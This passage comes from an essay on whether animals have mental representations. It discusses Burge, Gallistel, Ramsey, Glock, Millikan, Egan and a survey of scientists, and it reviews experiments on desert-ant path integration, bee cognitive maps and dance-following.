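The philosopher Tyler Burge has done the most to defend that weaker form, by distinguishing being wrong from failing. In an interview with Carlos Muñoz-Suárez, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), he says that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". An animal whose predator alarm goes off too easily might benefit if the extra running made it stronger and more agile. Its alarm would often be inaccurate but would still serve its biological function very well. If so, describing an animal's behaviour only as successful or unsuccessful leaves out something real. Opponents can still say that the animal responded appropriately to a sudden shadow and that "inaccurate" is the observer's word. To answer them, Burge has to show that accuracy explains something, which his argument about constancy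 is meant to do.

### Distance, time and number

In *The Organization of Learning* (1990), the psychologist Randy Gallistel holds that a brain represents some aspect of the world when processes in the brain correspond to that aspect and the animal uses the correspondence to adapt its behaviour. In his view, the best evidence that an animal represents the world is that it behaves as if it had added, subtracted or divided quantities that match quantities outside it.

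Hauser (2026), in *Thinking of Oneself as Someone*, gives numbers that can show how this works. An ant might have its nest stored as 200 steps away at 330 degrees and some food as 100 steps away at 40 degrees. If the ant measures clockwise from straight ahead, the nest is 30 degrees to its left and the food 40 degrees to its right, which puts 70 degrees between them. Once the ant has walked to the food, the old values for the nest are out of date. The correct distance is now

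$$d = \sqrt{200^2 + 100^2 - 2 \cdot 200 \cdot 100 \cdot \cos 70^\circ} \approx 191$$

steps, in a direction about 60 degrees to the left of the way the ant first faced. An ant that reliably sets off in that direction and covers that distance behaves as if it had worked this out. It cannot have learned the answer separately for every place it might find food, since there is no limit to the number of such places. So, Gallistel infers, something in the ant must carry a value for distance and a value for direction, and each new stretch of walking must alter both.

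Gallistel's evidence that animals represent time and number includes an experiment with ducks that David Harper published in 1982. Two people stood apart beside a pond and threw bread at different rates. Within about a minute, the ducks had divided themselves between the two in roughly the same proportion as the rates. Most had not yet caught any bread, so reward cannot easily explain where they went. Gallistel concluded that each duck had estimated the two rates, which requires a count and a duration, and had compared them. A simpler explanation is that every duck heads for falling bread but avoids crowds, which would spread the flock in something like the right proportion without any duck calculating a ratio.

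The general reply to Gallistel is that things can conform to a calculation without performing it. Planets follow Kepler's laws without representing anything. Burge, a leading defender of representation who thinks perceptual representation is widespread among animals, agrees with Gallistel's critics on this point and uses the same comparison. According to a review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a visual system no more represents the principles it operates by than the solar system represents the laws of planetary motion. In *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, Ganson, Bronner and Kerr quote his phrase "computation without representation" and note how much he relies on the distinction when he discusses navigation in arthropods, the group that includes ants.

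But unlike a planet, whose next movement depends on its present position and motion and the forces on it now, an ant moves in a way that depends on steps it took some time ago, which can affect it now only through whatever they left behind. Gallistel's argument therefore rests largely on the fact that those steps no longer act on the ant directly. The arithmetic specifies what the ant must have retained, which is something that varies with distance and something that varies with direction. That doesn't settle whether the ant has a representation, since a bucket left out in the rain also accumulates a running total.

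### The same size at any distance

Burge's own argument, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), concerns things in plain view. A post 80 centimetres tall, seen from 8 metres away, spans an angle of about 0.1 radians at the eye. From 16 metres it spans about 0.05 radians, and so does a 40-centimetre post at 8 metres. This is the same ambiguity as with the near and distant rocks, yet many animals can tell such posts apart, an ability psychologists call size constancy. Animals have similar constancies for shape and colour, which they can see as unchanged when the viewing angle or the lighting changes.

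Burge starts from perceptual constancy, an animal's ability to keep responding to one property of an object, such as its size, while the stimulation of its senses varies. Psychologists explain size constancy by describing how the visual system gets from the light reaching the eye to a state that attributes a size to the object. They also explain errors, such as the illusions of size created by the distorted Ames room. Burge argues that both explanations require states that can be accurate or inaccurate about the object, so an animal with perceptual constancies already represents things in the world as distinct from their effects on its senses. The animal does not need to reason or speak, because the processes are automatic and unconscious.

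Burge uses constancy to distinguish perceiving from merely sensing. An amoeba is sensitive to light, but the light's effect on it explains everything it does with that sensitivity, and calling its state "accurate" adds nothing to the explanation. Burge also classes human smell as mere sensing, because he thinks it has no constancies. He regards constancy as sufficient for perceptual representation and conjectures that it is also necessary.

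Gibson's followers answer that the post looks ambiguous only because Burge has left out the rest of the scene. Suppose a hare's eyes are 20 centimetres above flat ground. The horizon is level with its eyes, so it crosses an 80-centimetre post a quarter of the way up and a 40-centimetre post halfway up, however far away the posts are. The light therefore distinguishes the posts without the hare having to assume anything. A defender of Burge can reply that this works only on level ground, and that a hare using the horizon will misjudge a post on a slope. The two sides then disagree about whether the hare has made a mistake about size or the light has stopped specifying it, much as they disagreed about the diving gannet. Facchin argues against Burge's allies that if ambiguous images make vision representation-hungry, then direct accounts of vision have been tackling representation-hungry tasks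 since Gibson and can't be accused of avoiding them.

Other critics accept Burge's picture of vision science but doubt that constancy separates perception from mere sensing, as he claims. Ganson and colleagues use the example of the fruit fly, which turns to follow the scene when the scene moves. The fly's own turning also sweeps the scene across its eyes, and if it could not tell this from real movement of the scene, each turn would provoke a turn back and it would be paralysed. It can probably tell them apart by taking its own motor signals into account. The fly then responds stably to direction under changing stimulation, which is a constancy, but it already has all the information it needs to do so. Burge seems to have to say either that the fly perceives in his full sense or that this is not a genuine constancy, and Ganson and colleagues find no good reason for the second answer.

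They also find perception where there is no constancy of the relevant kind. People can judge the distance of something within about six metres from how far their eyes turn inwards to fix on it. Burge treats this as a clear case of perception, but the distance follows by geometry from the angles of the two eyes. So constancy does not seem to be what separates representing from responding. Constancy still shows that many animals respond to the object rather than its image, although a Gibsonian could welcome that result. And because the object stays in view throughout, constancy alone shows at most that error is possible, not that an animal can represent something absent.

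### What a state must do to count as a representation

None of the four arguments rules out a sceptic who admits that there is an inner state but denies that it stands for anything. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey tried to say what would settle this. As Schlicht and Starzak report, he complained that researchers can find representations everywhere only because they apply the word to any state that some input activates and that influences later processing. By that standard, the firing rate of a car's spark plugs represents the driver's wishes. The rate depends on various positions of the pedals and the cruise control, so it responds to something abstract in Clark and Toribio's sense, yet nobody thinks it stands for anything. Ramsey required a state to function as a stand-in, so that an explanation that left this out would miss how the system succeeds.

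The bacterium *E. coli* has an internal state that fails to qualify as a representation. Receptors in its membrane change shape with temperature, setting off chemical reactions that affect how its flagella rotate. This makes the bacterium more likely to change direction where it is too hot or too cold, so it moves towards places of suitable temperature. One can say that a certain receptor shape means "too warm", but the causal explanation is complete without this. Ganson and colleagues, following Dretske, add that if the surroundings changed so that the same receptor shape came to indicate something else, the bacterium would respond exactly as before.

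On Dretske's account of learning, a rat has a representation if it pursues white walls because it has found treats near them, and would stop if the treats were no longer there. Ramsey objected that learning may explain why the sight of white came to control the rat's movements, but a relay does not become a representation just because someone installed it for its reliability.

A state that passes can be very simple. Ramsey adapts an example by the philosopher Robert Cummins, in which a car with no sensors has to drive through an S-shaped course. Inside the car, a pin travels along a groove with the same S shape as the car moves forward, and the pin turns the wheels. At the first bend, the wheels turn because the groove bends there, and nothing from the walls has acted on the car. With a groove of a different shape, or on a different course, the car will crash. The groove guides the car without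 contact with the course, and it can be wrong about the course. To explain why the car gets through, one has to mention that the groove and the course have the same shape.

### Why a map is the standard example

Philosophers call the groove a structural representation, meaning that its parts relate to one another as the parts of the thing it represents do. A road map is the familiar case. If the scale is *k*, then for any two places *A* and *B* with marks *a* and *b*,

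$$\text{distance}(a,b) = k \cdot \text{distance}(A,B)$$

A map contains information beyond the individual facts used to make it. Suppose a bat has learned that a hill is 8 kilometres north of its cave and that a fruit tree is 6 kilometres east of the hill. If it stores these facts as marks in the right arrangement, the arrangement also fixes the tree's direction from the cave and its distance, 10 kilometres, although the bat may never have flown that way. If it stores them as two separate routes, it has to combine them to work out the direction and distance. This is why researchers who look for representations in animals so often look for maps, and why they are so interested in new routes.

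Hauser points out that a bat with a perfect map could not use it without knowing where on the map it is. A relay does not have this requirement. When researchers released fruit bats inside a deep crater, out of sight of every familiar landmark, the bats flew around at random and headed home only after clearing the cliffs. Hauser takes this to mean that the map must include a mark for the bat itself, which the bat updates from what it senses. The ant's stored distance and bearing to the nest include no such mark, since they are measured from the ant.

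Structural resemblance alone cannot be the whole test, though. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as it gets colder, so the order of its curvatures mirrors the order of the temperatures, and Facchin mentions doubts about whether states that track things really differ from states that resemble them in structure. The strip and the groove differ in how the system uses the structure. The strip's curve always follows the temperature of the air around it, while the groove already determines what the car will do at a bend it has not reached.

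Schlicht and Starzak report that the philosopher Anthony Chemero generalises the sceptics' complaint about the thermostat, that talk of representation predicts nothing further. The complaint is true of one run of the grooved car, which anyone could predict from the mechanics of the pin. But a person who has to choose a groove for a new course, or work out which courses an old groove will fail on, has to compare the shapes of groove and course. In an animal, the corresponding prediction concerns the pattern of its mistakes. If a bat steers by a map with one hill in the wrong place, it should go wrong in a predictable direction on every journey that depends on that hill, including journeys it has never made, and do well on the rest.

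## Views in between, and how much of the dispute is about words

One side saw a representation in the thermostat, the frog and the gannet where the other saw only a cause, but both sides predicted the same behaviour. Some philosophers conclude that there are better options than simply accepting or rejecting inner representations. Three of these keep part of each view.

### Beliefs that are not inside the animal

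The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock holds that many animals have beliefs and desires. His main target in *Animal Minds: A Non-Representationalist Approach* (2013) is lingualism, the view that only creatures with a language can believe, want or intend. He had already argued in *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000) that animals can have simple thoughts, and rejected Davidson's claim that a believer needs the concept of belief. He thought Davidson's other arguments showed that some thoughts depend on language, but not that animals have no thoughts.

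Glock also denies that a belief is an item inside the believer. To call a glass fragile is to say what it will do when something hits it, and nobody looks for the fragility among its parts. Similarly, to say that Malcolm's dog believes the cat is in the oak is to say that the dog is disposed to bark up that trunk, wait underneath, and lose interest in the oak if it sees the cat on a fence. The brain makes these dispositions possible, as the structure of the glass makes it fragile, but they belong to the whole animal. Glock follows Wittgenstein in resisting the "encephalocentric", or brain-centred, conception of the mind.

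This gives Glock a new answer to the argument from error, which is that the dog's mistake implies a mistaken state inside the dog. He can say that the dog is mistaken without saying that anything inside it is, just as someone can lose a game of chess without any part of her losing it.

The main objection is that dispositions are what psychologists want to explain. When the rat whose food had made it ill came to respond less to the tone, its dispositions changed, but saying so doesn't explain why. Philosophers disagree about human belief along the same line. Curry describes one camp, led by Eric Schwitzgebel, that identifies beliefs with patterns of dispositions, and another, led by Eric Mandelbaum, that identifies them with the underlying states. Glock can leave those states to neuroscientists, but then he has to allow that one of them may represent the food when it is absent, and may misrepresent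 it. His view is a theory of what beliefs are, and it is compatible with the rat having representations.

The dispositional view of belief can still guide research. Starzak and Newen link belief to dispositions that include the ways an animal combines information, and they think some animals qualify. For example, a dog that believes the cat is in the oak should change its mind when it hears a mew from the maple, whereas a dog that merely barks at the last tree in a chase should keep barking at the oak. The view also makes sense of a habit that the philosopher Geert Keil noticed in Glock and others, who credit animals with thought "only in an attenuated sense", since an animal could have only some of the dispositions that make up a human belief.

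### States that describe and direct at once

Andy Clark and Ruth Millikan keep inner representations but make them much simpler. In the 1990s both proposed that the most basic ones describe a situation and direct a response at the same time. One of Millikan's examples is a rabbit that thumps the ground when it notices danger. The thump means that danger is near, and it also sends the other rabbits running for cover. No rabbit has to accept a fact and then work out what to do. Millikan called such signs "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and thought that states inside an animal could work the same way.

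Clark's term was "action-oriented representation", and one of his examples was Toto, a robot built by Maja Matarić. Toto followed walls and stored each landmark as a combination of what it was sensing and how it was moving, such as a wall on its right while it headed south. Each landmark was a small process linked to its neighbours. When someone chose a goal landmark, activation spread from its process through the linked processes, and Toto set off in the direction from which the activation reached it. No other part of Toto had to read this map and plan a route. Toto therefore avoids Barton and Barrett's regress of inner readers, even though it found its way to places it could not sense.

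The objection is that the describing half may add nothing to the explanation. If a state always produces the same response, its cause and effect seem to explain everything, and Ramsey's complaint about relays applies. Millikan would answer that thumping persists among rabbits because thumps have often enough coincided with danger, so a thump without danger is a false alarm. Anyone who rejects the appeal to biological function in the frog's case will reject it here too.

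In the cases where the describing half clearly helps explain behaviour, it is not tied to any single response. The rat's expectation of food used to bring it to the tray and now keeps it away. Tolman's rats learned their maze before there was any food in it. Millikan recognised that humans have separate beliefs and desires, which can combine in many ways, and these rats seem to have something similar. The proposal therefore looks right for some animals and too simple for others. It also predicts that an animal whose states are all action-oriented will be unable to use for one purpose what it learned for another.

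### Content as a gloss

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Frances Egan accepts the mechanisms that neuroscientists describe but denies that being "about" something is an essential property of any of them. To describe a system that adds, researchers pair its physical states, such as patterns of firing neurons, with numbers, so that whenever the states paired with 2 and 3 occur, the system goes into the state paired with 5. The pairing describes how the states cause one another. Theorists similarly say that the brain subtracts one vector from another when it guides a hand to an object. A full theory also lists facts about the surroundings, including which outside conditions normally go with which inner states. Egan thinks such a theory is enough to explain why the hand reaches the object.

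She calls the added claim that a state represents the object a gloss, meaning an informal characterisation. The gloss is useful because people already describe the ability being explained in such terms, as knowing where something is. It also lets researchers classify each run of the mechanism as accurate or mistaken.

Egan's example is the frog. Flies, frog food and small dark moving things all correlate with the state that makes it snap. A theorist can read the state as "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, as "food" to explain how snapping helps it survive, or as "small dark moving thing" to explain how the prey-catching mechanism works. A frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken on the first two readings but not on the third. If Egan is right, the question of whether the gannet is wrong about its two seconds has no answer until someone says what they want to explain.

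Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, finds this unpersuasive. We can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but that does not show that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. Some interpretations are better than others because of how the mechanism works and the system and environment it works in. For example, the same kind of barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on where it is installed.

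Enactivists criticize Egan from the other side. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if talk of representation is only convenient labelling, we lose the main reason for positing representations, and some cognition may have no content at all. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies reply to Egan that ascribing content is essential to computational neuroscientists' work and so belongs in the theory.

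The frog is a convenient case for Egan because it doesn't treat its successes and mistakes differently. A jay that digs up an empty hole and starts looking elsewhere does, and that difference is harder to attribute to the explainer's purposes.

### Flexible behaviour without language

Some philosophers in the tradition of Davidson and Robert Brandom hold that mental content arises only within shared, rule-governed practices, above all language. Danón (2018), in *Neo-Pragmatism, Primitive Intentionality and Animal Minds*, describes a circularity that Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne found in this view. To join a game of football, a child must already recognise the ball and intend to play, and these look like states with content, which the practice was supposed to explain. Hutto and Satne avoid the circle by attributing to infants and animals a more basic directedness, the capacity to respond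 selectively to a thing without representing it in any particular way.

Danón doubts that this is enough for many animals. If an animal simply responds to a thing, it should respond the same way each time, unless, say, it has broken a leg or is running from a predator. Woodpecker finches vary how they treat twigs. They use twigs and cactus spines to reach larvae in holes too deep for their beaks, but they shorten a twig that is too long and break off side twigs that would catch. Nutcrackers test pine seeds by clicking and weighing them in their bills, and treat the edible ones differently.

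A defender of bare directedness can say that the birds respond to bundles of properties, such as this length with no side twigs. Danón answers that this leaves open which bundle matters. If we suppose instead that the finch takes the twig to be too big, we can predict that it would strip off plastic leaves an experimenter had added. But a Gibsonian could make the same prediction, because the finch can see whether the twig will fit the hole.

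Her case about hidden food is stronger. Scrub jays that had learned how quickly crickets rot looked first for buried crickets after one day and for buried peanuts after four. When they searched, they could not see which food was still good. The relevant difference was in what they had buried, where, and how long ago.

Hutto and Myin can accept that inner "stand-ins" for absent things guide such searches. They deny that stand-ins have content unless their being correct or incorrect plays a real part in explaining what the animal does. Danón thinks that recovery from error meets this condition. At first the jays went for the crickets even after four days, but they stopped after finding them rotten. In her view, the best explanation is that they responded to their expectation being wrong.

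A learning theorist could describe the same change with the Rescorla–Wagner equation, which is compatible with the jay having had either a wrong expectation or only a connection that the rotten crickets weakened. By this point, though, both sides have accepted that something in the jay stands in for the crickets.

### What 736 researchers said

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) used a survey to test whether working scientists had settled on a meaning for "representation". They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, then recruited participants through 14,338 emails and online advertisements. In total, 736 people completed the survey, and after exclusions they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

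Participants read four scenarios about invented experiments in which people looked at pictures, such as faces and houses, while researchers recorded from the fusiform face area, a part of the brain known for its response to faces. They rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the brain activity was *representing* the pictures, *being about* them, *identifying* them, *responding to* them, *processing* them or *carrying information* about them.

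| Scenario | What differed | Effect on "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | One neuron, or a whole brain area | No sign that it mattered |
| Specificity | Response to faces only, or to houses too | Psychologists agreed more when it was faces only; no clear effect among neuroscientists |
| Function | A bare correlation, or a response embedded in a wider network | None found |
| Error | Nothing; the face area responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists would not call this misrepresenting |

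A very large majority of participants said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether a particular piece of brain activity "represents" something, their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". They were much more willing to say that it "responds to", "processes" or "carries information" about something. Most answers lay near the middle, so the average was not the result of two opposed camps.

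Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is unclear, because scientists who use it commit to little about what a representation must be like. They also called it confused, because it mixes signs, such as smoke from a fire, with representations, such as maps, which can misrepresent things in a way that signs can't. In a *Precis* of the paper, they suggest that scientists could reform the concept, drop it, or accept it as useful partly because it is vague, as has happened with "gene".

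In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, Middlebrooks (2025) brought the two together with their critics. Favela said he would rather get rid of the word "representation". The neuroscientist John Krakauer replied that a week on a neurology ward would end anyone's doubts about mental representations, because disease can selectively destroy the capacity for them. He thought neuroscientists used the same word for something else, the correlation between a neuron's firing and a stimulus. Rosa Cao was content for neuroscientists to keep using the word, as long as nobody took the correlation to explain the mental capacity.

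In a commentary, Richmond (2023) accepted the survey's findings but not the conclusion that the concept of representation must be reformed or dropped. That conclusion would follow only if the concept were meant to sort brain activity into representations and everything else. Engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids, and a survey asking them whether traffic *is* a fluid would not show how the concept of a fluid helps them. Richmond thinks researchers should test what people can predict or discover by describing a brain in representational terms.

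Participants may also have been right to hesitate. The pictures were in view throughout, and participants learned only what some brain tissue responded to and, in one scenario, what it was connected to. Those facts don't settle whether the activity could occur without a face, or what would make it wrong, so "neither agree nor disagree" was a sensible answer. Machery conceded, in reply to a comment on the *Precis*, that people may have refused to say "misrepresents" because they knew too little about what the brain area was doing.

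### What an agreed definition would settle

If everyone adopted the strict definition, with its requirements about absence and error, cells that fire at a face in plain view or at a cricket's song would not count as representations on that evidence alone. Neither would a heart rate. Glock and his critics could agree that a jay believes its worms are under the sand and that something in its brain stands for them. Much of the dispute with Hutto and Myin would narrow to whether "can be wrong" requires more than leading the animal to the wrong place.

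Egan and Orlandi would still disagree, because they differ over whether standing for something is a fact about the animal alone or partly about the person explaining it. No definition settles that, and neither does an experiment on animals, since both expect the same behaviour.

The disagreements left for experimenters are about what animals can do. One is whether an ant or a jay retains specific information about a place it cannot sense, or relies throughout its journey on cues that an experimenter could remove. Another is whether the animal can use that information for a new purpose or to take a route it has never taken. A third, which remains however people define "representation", is whether a jay that moves its food is reacting to what a watching bird saw or only to where that bird was standing.

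## Finding the way home: ants, bees and maps

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* look for food on flat Saharan ground that often has no landmarks. An ant takes a winding path out, but when it finds food it runs straight back to a nest it cannot see. It either follows cues it senses on the way back or uses information it stored on the way out. Experimenters can test which by moving the ant before it starts back, or by changing the length of its legs.

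### A running total

The ant finds its way home by path integration, which sailors call dead reckoning. It keeps a running total of the distances and directions it has travelled, so it can head straight home at any point. It gets direction from the sun's position and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and distance from its own strides. According to *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants*, the distance estimate depends on the length of the strides as well as their number, since ants change their stride length with speed and load.

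Each stretch of walking is a vector, which has a length and a direction, and the ant behaves roughly as if it added the vectors together. If stretch *i* has length *s* and bearing θ, measured clockwise from north, then the ant's distances east and north of the nest are

$$x = \sum_i s_i \sin\theta_i, \qquad y = \sum_i s_i \cos\theta_i$$

An ant that walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north ends with *x* = 30 and *y* = 40. The nest is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away, at a bearing of about 217 degrees, roughly south-west. Both *x* and *y* stay up to date throughout the journey. Halfway along the northward stretch, the nest is about 36 metres away at a bearing of about 236 degrees. The ant's strides on the homeward run also count, so *x* and *y* shrink as it runs. When both reach zero, it stops running and starts to search.

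Now suppose someone picks the ant up just before it turns for home and puts it down 20 metres further east. It took no strides while it was being carried, so its total is still 30 east and 40 north, although it is now 50 metres east and 40 metres north of the nest. It runs 50 metres at 217 degrees, parallel to the route it would have taken if left alone, and starts searching 20 metres east of the nest. Real ants do this, as the neurobiologist Randolf Menzel (2023) reports in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, a review of his own and others' experiments.

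Many researchers read this as an error in a stored quantity. Nothing where the ant stops resembles a nest, so no cue there explains why it stops. The length and direction of the run match the outward journey, which has already ended. An ant that the experimenter carries 20 metres east also ends up 20 metres too far east. Unlike the woman who still walks around her missing sideboard out of habit, an ant that has wandered out by a new route may never have run this course before.

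### Ants on stilts

If the total depends on strides, changing the length of an ant's legs should make the total wrong. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf trained ants to walk 10 metres from their nest to a feeder along a channel with plain grey walls and a floor of fine sand. They caught the ants at the feeder, glued pig bristles to the legs of some as stilts, and cut the legs of others short. They then put each ant in a parallel channel and recorded where it stopped running home and began to pace back and forth. They tested 25 ants in each condition. Some days later, after the same ants had walked to the feeder on their altered legs, the experimenters tested them again.

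| Legs | Typical stride | Median run home, legs changed at the feeder | Median run home after walking out on the changed legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13.0 mm | 10.20 m (legs unchanged) | – |
| Stilts | 14.8 mm | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 8.6 mm | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The later test shows that altered legs alone did not spoil the ants' judgement, because the ants misjudged the distance only when their legs changed length between the outward and homeward runs. Something about the outward strides must therefore have lasted until the homeward run. A fixed habit does not explain the results well either. The ants had practised the route on normal legs for at least a day, at about 770 strides each way. If they had simply learned to run 770 strides, the ants on stilts should have overshot in the later test too, unless they had relearned the number very quickly.

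Wittlinger and his colleagues could also rule out other ways of gauging distance. An ant that timed its outward journey would have run home for about 32 seconds, covering only 9 metres at the speed they recorded for ants on stilts. The visual flow of the ground beneath an ant contributes little. In an earlier experiment, ants would have run 26 metres if they had relied only on this flow, but they ran 11.24. Ants can judge distance even in complete darkness.

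Stride length does not fully predict how far the ants ran. Stumps made strides a third shorter, which predicts a run of about 6.8 metres, fairly close to the 5.75 the ants ran. But stilts made strides only 14 per cent longer, which predicts 11.6 metres, and the ants ran 15.3. The researchers closed most of this gap by assuming that ants on stilts ran faster and so took even longer strides, although these ants had run slightly slower than normal ones. A follow-up study, *The desert ant odometer* (2007), describes a gauge that allows for stride length and walking speed. Since stilts can fool the ant, it presumably judges its stride from how it moves its legs and treats their length as fixed. These results raise doubts about how the ant measures distance, but not about whether it keeps the measurement.

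Unlike the bucket left out in the rain, the ant can use its total to find its way to different places. Menzel describes an experiment in which an ant heading for a familiar feeder had to go through a tunnel that led in the wrong direction. When it came out, it ran straight to the feeder without searching. If the feeder was 20 metres north of the nest, for example, and the tunnel ended 15 metres east of the nest, the ant had to run 25 metres north-west, which was neither the way from the nest to the feeder nor the way home. To do this, it must have remembered the feeder's position and combined it with its own current position. The same kind of total can therefore lead the ant to food as well as home. It stands for a place the ant cannot sense, guides the ant there, and is wrong when someone moves the ant, which is all that the strict definition of a representation requires.

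### What a map would add

If someone carries the ant away, its total does not change to reflect the move. An animal with a cognitive map, a representation of how places lie relative to one another that allows new routes between them, could still find its way home, provided it could recognise where on the map it was.

Since Tolman, researchers have looked for cognitive maps by testing whether animals take shortcuts. But the ant in the tunnel took a shortcut using no more than two vectors measured from the nest. *Navigating space and the developing mind*, a review of spatial thinking, calls it a misconception to equate shortcuts with cognitive maps, and notes that even Tolman's experiments did not strictly prove that his rats had one. In *The internal maps of insects*, however, Barbara Webb, who built the cricket robot, argues that an insect already has a true geometric map, at least implicitly,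 because its stored vectors all start from the nest and use the same sky compass.

That would make a map of sorts widespread among insects, but would leave open whether any insect can tell where it is from the look of the land. To test this, researchers move an animal to another place within an area it knows well. In an experiment published in 2005, Menzel and his colleagues trained honeybees to a feeder, caught them, carried them in a dark box to another part of their territory, and tracked them by radar using a small antenna on each bee's back. The bees first flew the course they had been about to fly when caught, as an ant would. After searching for a while, about two-thirds flew straight back to the hive, and the others flew to the feeder and then home along the usual route. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* adds that these last flights covered several hundred metres and that the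 bees could see neither the hive nor the feeder when they began them. Menzel knows of no comparable behaviour in ants.

### Bees that woke at the wrong time

The main rival explanation doesn't require a map. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, simulated an insect with path integration and a store of landmark memories not connected in an overall layout. Suppose a bee remembers that home is 400 metres west of a bush and 300 metres north of a ditch. If it is midway between the two, it can average these vectors to get 200 metres west and 150 metres north, which is exactly right. It doesn't need to know where the bush and the ditch are relative to each other.

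This explanation is testable because the stored vectors are compass directions, and bees use the sun as their compass. The sun moves, so a bee corrects for the time of day with an internal clock. In *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014), including Menzel and Gallistel, caught bees at a feeder at nine in the morning and kept some of them under general anaesthetic for six hours, which delays the clock. These bees woke in the afternoon with their clocks still set to the morning, so their sun compass was far off. If they steered by vectors tied to the sun, they should have gone astray on every part of the journey.

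The clock-shifted bees did go astray on the first part of the flight. They set off on an average bearing of 24 degrees, against 322 degrees for the controls, a difference of 62 degrees. The test for a map was the flight home after the search. A bee that starts 500 metres from the hive and flies 500 metres with an error of 62 degrees finishes about 515 metres from the hive, no closer than it began. But 19 of the 24 clock-shifted bees got home, as did 11 of the 13 controls, and they took about as long, 154 seconds on average against 140. In another experiment, a line of bushes was visible from the release sites, and the bees flew towards it at once, whether or not their clocks had been shifted.

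The samples were small. The researchers calculated that the data favoured "no effect" by about 3.5 to 1 over the hypothesis that the anaesthetic could harm homing by any amount. The data favoured neither side when "no effect" was compared with a drop of at most a fifth in the success rate, so a mild impairment is possible. But if homing relied on home vectors tied to the sun, the anaesthetic should have impaired it severely. The experiment therefore counts against such vectors, provided that the anaesthetic did what the researchers thought.

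Cheeseman and colleagues went further and concluded that the bee's brain builds an integrated map that represents distances and directions. The biologist Fred Dyer told Scientific American that the results were good evidence against vector addition based on the sun, but that he was not yet convinced that bees have a map. Dyer, Webb and eleven others then replied in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (Cheung, Collett and colleagues, 2014) that the experiment had tested only one alternative to a map and left out another. Insects can also steer by comparing what they see now with a view they remember, without a sun compass or a map.

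An insect can find the direction home by turning until the scene around it best matches a view it stored while facing home. This often works from places near where it stored the view, too. To see whether it would work here, Cheung and colleagues estimated the distances of the tree lines from online maps and reconstructed the panorama at the coarse resolution of a bee's eye. They then compared the view from a feeder towards the hive with the views from two release sites. At both sites, the best match lay close to the direction of the hive.

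They also questioned whether the anaesthetic had shifted the bees' clocks, as it might only have erased their home vectors. In the experiment without the bushes, a clock-shifted bee should, by coincidence, have set off towards the feeder, and at least eight of the 24 bees went there first. Those bees may just have been flying to a place they knew.

Menzel replies that the skyline in the test area rose less than two degrees above the horizon, about the limit of what a bee can see, and that the bees flew home fast and straight. This weakens the reconstruction, but the bees could still have matched views of the ground, a possibility Cheung and colleagues also mentioned. Menzel's own experiments suggest that bees use the ground a great deal. Bees that had learned to fly along a gravel road followed other paths parallel to it when he released them elsewhere. He also replies that a bee's clock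 takes days to readjust, but this does not answer the objection if the anaesthetic erased the home vector.

Menzel now describes the bee's map as a network of remembered aerial pictures. Each picture is tied to compass directions and a home vector, and is joined to neighbouring pictures where their contents overlap. Cheung and colleagues' account also relies on remembered views. Researchers still dispute whether the bee has joined its views into a single layout that lets it plot a course to a place from which it has no remembered view.

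### A place known only from a dance

Honeybees make it possible to test this, because they can learn about places they have never visited. A bee that has found food dances a figure of eight on the comb. The angle of the straight run in the middle gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the length of the run gives the distance. In one of the experiments Menzel reviews, bees learned one feeding site from their own flights and then followed dances for another. When both sites were 650 metres from the hive and 30 degrees apart, the bees flew from one to the other, a distance of about 340 metres. When the sites were still 650 metres from the hive but 60 degrees apart, the flight between them was as long as the flight home, and the bees went home. When the sites were 300 metres from the hive and 60 degrees apart, however, they flew from one to the other. So a bee can combine a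 vector from its own flights with one from another bee's dance. Like the ant in the tunnel, it could do this with vectors measured from the nest, as Menzel grants.

In *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) caught bees leaving the hive after following a dance and released them at five other sites in their territory. The food was 384 metres from the hive at a bearing of 60 degrees. A bee that treats the dance only as a flying instruction should fly 384 metres at 60 degrees from its release site and search there, at what the researchers call the virtual location. Since none of these bees had ever found food at the real location, they had no home vector from it and no remembered view of it to match.

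The bees began by flying roughly the course indicated by the dance, but many then searched towards the real food. Of the bees released at the two sites west of the hive, 17 and 28 per cent came closer to the real location than to the virtual one. At the three sites east of the food, the figures were 45, 69 and 94 per cent. Bees from a distant hive, released at two of the same sites, mostly circled nearby and disappeared, so the first group must have used their knowledge of the land.

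The strongest results come from the eastern release sites, which are also the hardest to interpret. From the east, the hive lies beyond the food, so a bee drifting home could also come closer to the food than to the virtual location. Wang and colleagues left the final straight flight home out of the analysis, which removes part of this problem. From the west, a bee had to fly past the hive to reach the food, and most bees released there stayed closer to the virtual location. However, bees released in the east cut their first flight short, which an instruction to fly a certain distance would not explain. They might do this if they recognised the ground and could tell that they were already beyond the food.

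Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that a walking bumblebee can move several vectors from path integration into long-term memory, keep them side by side, and recall them at a familiar place to find its way home. Any map made of vectors would need this kind of memory.

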